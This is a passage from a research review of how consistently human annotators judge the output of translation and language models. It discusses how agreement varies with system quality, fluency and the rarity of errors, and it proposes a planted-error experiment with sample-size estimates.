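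*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how agreement depends on the systems being compared. The study covered six systems that search the scientific literature and write long, referenced reports. Five experts ranked the reports in sets of three, typically spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Two experts ranked each set, and the researchers turned the rankings into 600 comparisons between pairs of reports.

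| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% |
| Best, middle and worst | 64.1% |
| Three best | 57.0% |
| Two best | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

Experts agreed far more often when comparing the best system with the worst (73.1%) than when comparing the two best (55.3%). But agreement on the two best was no lower than the average for all six systems, which included several weaker ones. As in WMT's rankings, agreement seems to depend more on how close two reports are in quality than on how good they are. A comparison between two weak systems of similar quality would test this, because experts should find it just as hard to choose between them, but Hwang and colleagues don't report one. If they sampled the systems evenly, each pair had only about 40 comparisons, so chance could explain some of the gap in agreement.

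Ties lowered these figures too, because the researchers counted a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other preferred a report. They write that giving half credit in such cases would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. They probably gave full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite reports in about 17% of comparisons, and most disagreements were about whether the reports differed enough to prefer one.

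People also contradict themselves on close choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 choices after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had originally found one answer only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

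A larger data set shows a much smaller effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences. It reports how often one annotator preferred the same response as the others. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher when the others' preference was strong than when it was weak, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.0 to 4.3 points. The analysis excluded pairs on which the other annotators disagreed among themselves. Many of those were presumably close calls, so the full effect is probably larger.

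### Why people prefer different answers

People can prefer different answers even if neither contains an error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the reasons for disagreement in two collections of preference data. Some requests were ambiguous, and the answers were based on different but reasonable interpretations. Other disagreements came from layout, the level of technical detail, personal taste or the way a model declined a request. The people who classified these reasons agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 to 0.59.

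A stronger model won't necessarily remove such disagreements. If someone asks how vaccines work, one reader may prefer a paragraph and another a detailed list, even if both answers are flawless. As serious errors disappear, readers could choose more often by taste and so agree less often on which answer is better. This would resemble the claim about translation, except that readers would disagree about preferences rather than errors.

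*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while those who reread parts of the text agreed more often. Annotators may go back and forth when the answers are nearly equal, and rereading may help them notice something they had missed. The study didn't assign people a way of reading, so neither habit necessarily caused the difference in agreement.

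Hwang and colleagues also asked experts to review 151 cases in which the experts' answers had differed from those of a program that marked some paragraphs of the reports as irrelevant to the question. The experts kept their own answer only about 15% to 17% of the time, and otherwise accepted the program's answer or said that the matter was subjective. Experts whose questions came from a neighbouring area accepted the program's answer more often, while those who had written the questions on their own specialities more often called the difference subjective.

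Greater knowledge therefore didn't make the answer clearer. The less specialised experts may have missed something that the program's reasons helped them see, while the specialists could see a case for either answer. However, the researchers picked the reports with the most disagreement, and a persuasive explanation from the program could have swayed people even when it was wrong.

### Separate results for several models

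*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) is one of the few studies that report agreement for each model. Two people judged six models' responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The table gives the unweighted average kappa over the three languages.

| | Is the answer harmful? | Is it helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
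| Gemini 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The two Llama models offer the clearest comparison between a weaker and a stronger model, since both come from Meta and one has almost nine times as many parameters as the other. Annotators agreed slightly more on both questions when judging the larger model's output. Across all six models, agreement doesn't clearly rise or fall with ability.

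The results by language weakly suggest the opposite. Average kappa for harmfulness was 0.84 in English, 0.85 in Yoruba and 0.89 in Pidgin, and for helpfulness it was 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. Models have trained on far more English than Yoruba or Pidgin and probably write it more fluently. But the two annotators disagreed about the harmfulness of only 32 of the 720 English answers, or about five per model, so a few answers could account for the lower kappa.

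In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected far more judgements, on models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Professional writers composed conversations, and each model wrote its own version of the next reply. Five annotators saw the human reply and the model's reply without being told which was which. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's reply continued the conversation reasonably.

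Average kappa was 0.33. Annotators agreed most on paraphrases of the human reply and replies chosen at random, both of which the researchers had added as a check. Agreement was "consistent across all other models". The paraphrases received the highest ratings and the random replies the lowest, so agreement did not simply fall as quality rose.

The random replies also show that people can agree about an error in well-written text. In one conversation, a user asks for a pizza made of inedible ingredients, and a random reply begins, "flower arranging. That's a real course?" The sentences are natural English, but anyone can see that they don't belong in that conversation.

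This is still a limited test of fluency. All the models wrote fluently, and each earned more than 80% of the possible points for reasonableness, so the study had no truly clumsy system for comparison. Subasic and colleagues also give no kappa for individual models, so the agreement they call "consistent" could include a small decline. Newer models didn't always score higher, either. GPT-4o scored below GPT-3.5, apparently because its replies were wordier and less engaging.

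### When people can check the answer

Agreement can be almost perfect if the task has a short, known answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, asked three graduate researchers to judge answers from GPT-3.5, a small version of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One set of questions was ambiguous, and the other required several facts to answer. The judges saw the correct answer beside each model's answer and marked the model's answer true or false.

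| | Agreement, ambiguous questions | Kappa | Agreement, multi-fact questions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.3% | 0.972 | 98.3% | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.976 | 98.3% | 0.978 |
| Gemini | 97.0% | 0.953 | 98.3% | 0.977 |

These figures mean that all three judges gave the same verdict on 291 to 295 of the 300 answers in each cell. The answers were fluent, but according to an automatic check against the correct answers, the models got about a third of the ambiguous questions wrong and about half of the others. Fluency evidently doesn't prevent people from agreeing about an error when they can see the correct answer.

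The guidelines also settled most of the cases that might have caused disputes. Judges were to accept paraphrases and accurate extra details, reject answers that left out something essential, and look up facts if unsure. They discussed unclear cases to reach a consensus, which would have raised agreement further if the published figures include their revised verdicts.

*SAGE* can't show whether agreement changes with model quality, because its three models were about equally accurate. Kappa can fall when one label is rare, but wrong answers were common in this study, so rarity did not lower it.

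Without a correct answer to consult, people can fail to recognise a false statement even when someone points to it. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), a researcher inserted false information into 88 Korean answers that human evaluators had rated highly. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. The researchers kept the 54 answers that all three recognised as false and discarded the other 34 (39%) because reviewers could not identify the error.

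The reviewers didn't have to search for the false passages, so inattention is unlikely to explain these failures. They may not have known the relevant facts, or some of the changes may have been too subtle to count as clearly false. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers, so an assertive tone could lead reviewers to miss even more errors in an ordinary evaluation, where nobody highlights the false passages.

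Lack of knowledge could also explain the low overlap on factual errors in the news paragraphs. Dou and colleagues told workers to mark a factual error only if they knew the statement was wrong, and to use a separate label for anything they would need to look up. Their example of a factual error is "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". A worker who knows Trudeau is a Canadian politician will mark it, but one who doesn't has no reason to, however carefully they read. Translation annotators face this problem less often because the source text usually shows what the translation should say.

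### Clear instructions or a wide range of quality?

Text simplification means rewriting a difficult sentence in plainer language. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, report much higher agreement on this task than earlier researchers had found. They had four sizes of the Llama 3 model simplify the same 20 difficult sentences. Three experts in language technology then scored the 80 results from 1 to 5.

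Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.67. The researchers credit clear instructions, a well-defined scale and better sentence pairs. Some of the older material was clumsy and incomplete. For example, one system had reduced a sentence about a news agency's yearly stylebook update to ", the stylebook is updated."

Liu and colleagues also had seven language models score the new collection and two older ones, which helps separate the effect of the sentences from the effects of the human raters and their instructions.

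| Collection | Source of the simplifications | Agreement among people | Agreement among seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela-Likert | People and older systems | 0.05–0.21 | 0.66 |
| SimpEval2022 | People and more recent models, including GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| SynthSimpliEval | Four sizes of Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On Newsela-Likert, the language models agreed well but the people hardly agreed. The sentences could therefore probably be judged consistently, and the low human agreement may have come from the raters or their instructions. On SimpEval2022, the language models agreed much less than on Newsela-Likert, perhaps because the simplifications were too similar in quality for either group to rank reliably. This comparison assumes that what is easy for language models to score consistently is also easy for people, which may not be true.

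The wide range of quality in the models' output could explain much of the high agreement among the three experts. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the experts' scores correlated at 0.76 with model size. Including both very weak and very strong models raises the intraclass correlation.

If the experts had scored only one of the models, we estimate that the intraclass correlation would fall from 0.67 to about 0.2 to 0.4, assuming they were equally consistent on every model. An intraclass correlation of 0.67 means that disagreement between experts accounts for 0.33 of the variation. The correlation with model size implies that differences between the four models account for roughly 0.45 to 0.58, depending on whether the researchers used average or individual scores. That leaves about 0.10 to 0.22 for differences between simplifications by the same model. The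 intraclass correlation within one model would therefore be between 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.33) and 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.33).

The lower end of that range is close to the 0.23 for SimpEval2022, so clearer instructions may have contributed less to the improvement than the published figures suggest. The estimate is rough because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and relies on only 20 source sentences. Liu and colleagues don't report agreement for each model size, so it is unclear whether the experts agreed less about the largest model's simplifications than about the smallest model's.

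## What study would settle the matter?

The systems that researchers have compared differ in fluency, accuracy and error rate at the same time. To tell whether annotators disagree because they miss errors, because they dispute what counts as an error, or because errors are rare, researchers would have to put the same errors into fluent and clumsy versions of the same text, then ask annotators about the errors they left unmarked. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though two studies of ordinary users resemble parts of it.

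Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), measured users' trust in a translation system but did not require them to find errors. Average trust fell by 1.19 points (from 3.50 to 2.31) after a translation that read badly, but by only 0.21 after a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors more carefully. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. The visitors read four Spanish messages with English translations, rated each translation and chose the picture that matched the message. Two of the translations contained an error. For example, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages". Visitors with good Spanish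 noticed both bad English and wrong meanings. Those with some Spanish noticed only the bad English, and those with none noticed neither.

This suggests that readers who can't check the source properly can easily miss a wrong meaning. But Xiao and colleagues never put the same wrong meaning into both good and bad English, so they can't say whether the good English hid it. They also asked for an overall verdict instead of marks, and only 36 of the visitors had the level of Spanish expected of an annotator.

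### The same errors in two versions

A better test would start with correct translations and give each one a fluent and a clumsy wording. The researchers would then plant the same error in both. For the German notice that the pharmacy closes at twelve on Wednesdays, the two versions might be:

> The pharmacy opens at twelve on Wednesdays.

> At twelve on Wednesdays, the pharmacy performs its opening.

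Both say "open" where the German says "close", and both are grammatical.

Most schemes count clumsy wording as an error. An annotator using ESA could mark "performs its opening" as a minor error, and the clumsy version would then have two errors while the fluent version had one. The instructions should therefore tell annotators to ignore awkward phrasing and mark only changes of meaning, grammatical errors and an unsuitable tone. Some annotators will mark awkward phrases anyway, so the main comparison should use only the planted errors.

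In both versions, half of the sentences would contain one planted error and the rest would contain none. The errors should range from plain mistakes, such as a wrong number or a missing "not", to debatable choices, like "Thanks for bearing with us" on a formal notice, with major and minor examples of each. Before the experiment, a separate panel of translators would see each planted error highlighted and say whether it is an error, to measure how disputed each one is. Other readers would rate the fluency of both versions without seeing the source. Xiao and colleagues checked their material in a similar way and kept only 16 translations.

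Another batch of fluent sentences would contain errors in only one sentence out of ten. Comparing it with the main fluent batch would show how rarer errors affect the results when fluency stays the same. Annotators should mark this batch in a separate session, because people who have just found many errors may search harder.

Ten professional translators could mark the errors in two groups of five. One group would read half of the sentences in the fluent version and the rest in the clumsy one, and the other group would do the reverse. Every version would have five sets of marks, and nobody would read the same sentence in both wordings. MQM's guidelines, which Freitag and colleagues summarise, recommend three annotators per text and a calibration set of known errors to check annotators' competence. Having five makes it easier to tell an error that one careless person missed from one that divides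 the group.

### Three rounds of judgement

In the first round, annotators would see the source but no human translation, and they would not discuss their work. Klubička and colleagues allowed both discussion and a human translation.

In the second round, each annotator would see every passage that anyone in the group had marked, one at a time, and accept or reject it as an error. They would not know who had marked it or how many people had. The researchers would add the planted errors that nobody found, and also highlight some correct words, because people tend to agree with a highlight. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, reviewers left some false marks in place, though they could do that simply by not responding to them.

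Two months later, annotators would mark a fifth of the sentences again from scratch. An annotator who missed an error by chance may well find it the second time, but one who saw it and thought it acceptable will probably leave it unmarked again.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose annotators notice 90% of the planted errors in clumsy text and, when they notice one, call it an error 90% of the time. The table shows what should happen if fluent text lowers the chance of noticing to 60%, lowers the chance of calling it an error to 60%, or changes neither. If agreement drops only because errors are rarer in fluent text, the results should match the last column, since both versions here contain equally many errors.

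| Share of planted errors | Clumsy text | Fluent text, if errors are missed | Fluent text, if errors are disputed | Fluent text, if only rarity matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by each annotator, first round | 81% | 54% | 54% | 81% |
| Two annotators disagree, first round | 31% | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| Accepted by each annotator, second round | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Two annotators disagree, second round | 18% | 18% | 48% | 18% |
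| Same annotator gives the same answer two months later | 84% | 57% | 89% | 84% |

The figures assume that annotators judge independently, that whether they notice an error is random each time, and that those who notice it always give the same verdict.

Missed errors and disputed errors both raise disagreement from 31% to 50% in the first round, so that round can't distinguish between them. In the second round, the extra disagreement over fluent text disappears if annotators had missed the errors, but grows from 19 to 30 percentage points if they dispute them. Dividing the share of errors marked by the share accepted also estimates the share annotators noticed, which is 54 / 90, or 60%, for missed errors and 54 / 60, or 90%, for disputed errors.

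Repeating the annotation after two months tests whether annotators disagree because they hold firmly different standards. If they still disagree in the second round but often contradict their own earlier marks, they are probably wavering over borderline cases.

If agreement falls because errors are rare, it should fall only in the batch with fewer errors, and by about as much as the prevalence formula predicts. A bigger drop would suggest that annotators also search less carefully when errors are rare.

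The result will probably be a mixture of the two effects. For example, fluency might lower the chance of noticing an error from 90% to 80%, have no effect on verdicts about tone, and make odd word choices more acceptable. It is therefore better to estimate both effects for each type of error than to choose between them.

### What would count against the original suggestion

Klubička and colleagues suggested that errors in fluent output are harder to detect, "or rather" more debatable. Both claims would be wrong if annotators noticed and accepted the same share of planted errors in the two versions. The evidence against them would be even stronger if annotators found more errors in the fluent version, which is quite possible because a wrong word may stand out in an otherwise clean sentence.

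If annotators missed more errors in fluent text but accepted nearly all of them as errors in the second round, the result would suggest that fluency makes errors harder to notice. It would count against the explanation the researchers seemed to prefer, that fluency makes errors harder to judge.

A statistically insignificant difference would not refute either part of the claim, since a small study can miss a real effect. To refute one, the confidence interval has to be narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. With 140 planted errors in each version and five annotators, the 95% interval for the difference in marking rates would extend about 7 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 250 errors in each version. These figures assume that annotators mark about 81% of the errors and that their marks on the same error have a correlation of 0.4, because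 some errors are harder than others.

Defenders of the suggestion could object that real clumsy translations are worse than "performs its opening", and that their broken grammar makes annotators more alert. A third version with broken grammar around the planted error would test this. It would contain more errors than the other two, but researchers could still compare how often annotators found the planted one.

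### Errors that systems really make

A more serious weakness of planted errors is that they may be cruder than the mistakes of a good system. A researcher who changes "closes" to "opens" knows exactly what is wrong, but a good system is more likely to choose a word that is nearly right or to misread a pronoun three sentences back. If natural errors are subtler than planted ones, the experiment will underestimate how often annotators miss or dispute errors in practice.

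One remedy is to collect real errors from the best systems and rewrite the sentences around them clumsily. Both versions then contain the same natural error, and only the text around it differs. This won't work for errors that depend on a particular phrasing, but it should work for most wrong facts and omissions.

A companion study could use unaltered translations, starting with the public data from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. The data cover 497 segments in eight Russian versions, and the professional translators also scored accuracy and fluency separately, from 1 to 100. The researchers conclude that the best systems may have overtaken the human translation in accuracy while remaining behind it in fluency, so the two need not rise together. It should therefore be possible to find translations that are about equally accurate but differ in how well they read.

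A rough version of the experiment needs no new annotation, because WMT's annotators have already marked the same translations under ordinary conditions. Researchers could calculate what share of the errors marked by the professionals WMT's annotators also marked, and compare that share between more and less fluent segments for errors of the same type and severity. If fluent text hides errors or makes them more debatable, the share should be lower in the more fluent segments. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require new annotators to accept or reject the professionals' marks, as in the second round of the full experiment.

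However, nobody has a complete list of natural errors, so the comparison would omit any that the professionals missed. The most fluent segments might have the most missed errors. The planted errors don't have this problem, which is why both studies are needed.

### How many sentences?

Klubička and colleagues reported "all errors" kappas of 0.56 for the phrase-based system and 0.44 for the neural one. To estimate how many sentences a study would need to show that a difference of this size is real, we can assume that two annotators make one yes-or-no judgement per sentence and that chance agreement is 0.5.

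The first step is to turn each kappa back into raw agreement, which is Pe + kappa × (1 − Pe):

- phrase-based: 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.78
- neural: 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.72

So the study has to distinguish 78% agreement from 72%, a gap of 0.06. On any one sentence the annotators either agree or don't, and the variance of such an outcome is the share of agreements times the share of disagreements:

- phrase-based: 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716
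- neural: 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016

The variances add up to 0.3732. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard multipliers are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of sentences per system is therefore:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3732 / 0.06² ≈ 813

The Croatian study had 100 sentences. At that size, the observed gap of 0.12 between the two kappas equals its standard error, so it is about as large as chance alone would produce. A study of that size would detect a real gap of 0.12 about 17% of the time, and the gap would have to be about 0.34 to be detected 80% of the time. This calculation is only a guide to the published figures, because the "all errors" kappas combine many categories and the systems translated the same sentences.

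Medical researchers get similar numbers. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example in which 503 patients are needed to distinguish a kappa of 0.70 from a fixed minimum of 0.60. Comparing two measured kappas takes a larger sample because both are uncertain. By the method above, distinguishing 0.70 from 0.60 would take about 900 items in each group.

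Sentences from the same document also tend to share difficulties, so each adds less information than an unrelated one. *Evaluating Multimodal Vision Frontier Models for Grading Neuroforaminal Stenosis on Lumbar Spine* addresses the same problem in spinal scans, where each patient contributes ten nerve openings. It multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of openings per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten openings and a correlation of 0.25, the multiplier is 3.25, which raised the required sample from about 150 openings to 487.

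In translation, even a weak correlation between sentences from the same document increases the sample needed. With ten sentences per document and a correlation of 0.05, the experiment would need about 1,180 sentences instead of 813. The Chinese study took its 100 sentences from six documents, so with the same correlation they would provide only as much information as about 56 unrelated sentences. The new experiment should therefore use short passages from many documents.

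The study would need fewer sentences with five annotators, because they form ten pairs. If sentences vary smoothly in how likely annotators are to mark them, about 280 sentences per version would be enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.56 from one of 0.44. Half of the sentences would contain a planted error, and those 140 errors per version would be enough to detect a fall from 81% to about 71% in the share of errors that annotators mark.

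The study would take a modest amount of annotator time. In the main part of the first round, ten annotators would each read 280 sentences, for 2,800 readings. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports a median of 2.46 minutes per segment for the selected ESA annotators. At that rate, the readings would take about 115 hours, or less than 12 hours per person. The later rounds and the batch with rare errors would add to this.

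### What existing annotations can show

Researchers can test part of the claim now, with marks that people have already made.

| Annotations | Annotators per translation | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Croatian, 2018 | 2 | Checking how certain the original kappas are | 100 sentences per system |
| English to Chinese, 2020 | 2 | Repeating the check on two neural systems | Sentences from only six documents |
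| WMT 2023, MQM | 3 | Modelling agreement on individual errors | No separate fluency scores |
| WMT 2025, ESA | 2, and up to 40 on shared tasks | Separating strict annotators from difficult errors | No error categories |

The Croatian data are the obvious place to start, and their repository, *mqm eng cro*, also points to the Chinese annotations. A researcher could draw 100 sentences at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculate the kappas, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much they vary. All three translations of a sentence should stay together in each draw. Almaghout and colleagues did much the same with 10,000 draws when they compared people with language models, though they did not examine agreement by system quality.

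A new panel could also carry out a belated second round, accepting or rejecting each of the 1,366 marks the two Croatian annotators made. If the errors left in the neural output were more debatable, the panel should split more often over marks on that output. If the annotators had missed more of those errors, the panel should accept most of the marks that only one annotator made.

The WMT data from 2023 allow a more general analysis. The news portion that *MQM Re-Annotation* used has 5,252 translations, each marked by three people. For every error that one annotator marked, a statistical model could predict whether another annotator marked it too, based on:

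- the quality of the system
- the severity and category of the error
- the number of errors in the segment
- the length of the segment
- which two annotators were involved

*Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* found lower agreement on longer segments, possibly because they are harder to read, so the model should include length. It should also include the number of errors, as a measure of how rare they are. If agreement still falls as system quality rises after controlling for the other variables, rarity and a changing mix of errors can't fully explain the drop.

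The measures of quality and error rate must not come from the two annotators whose agreement the model predicts. Otherwise a segment where both overlooked the same errors would look like a good translation with high agreement. With three annotators, the third can supply the error count, and the system's scores on other segments can serve as the measure of quality. Someone would also have to add a measure of fluency, because a better system may be more accurate without being more fluent. For example, readers could rate the translations without seeing the source.

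Good systems make fewer errors almost by definition, so separating quality from error rate will be hard if the model compares only system averages. The analysis needs exceptions, such as a difficult segment where even the best system made several errors, and finding enough of them takes a lot of data. In the 2025 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues collected 378 annotations per system for English to Japanese, which is fewer than 200 segments judged twice. That is too few to compare two systems, but modeling all 19 together could reveal a trend.

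Another advantage of the 2025 data is that all 40 English-to-Japanese annotators completed the same fixed task. An error that 38 of them marked is clearly different from one that 20 marked, a difference that is hard to see with only two annotators. Showing each annotator the disputed errors again would reveal whether those who hadn't marked them had overlooked them or thought them acceptable.
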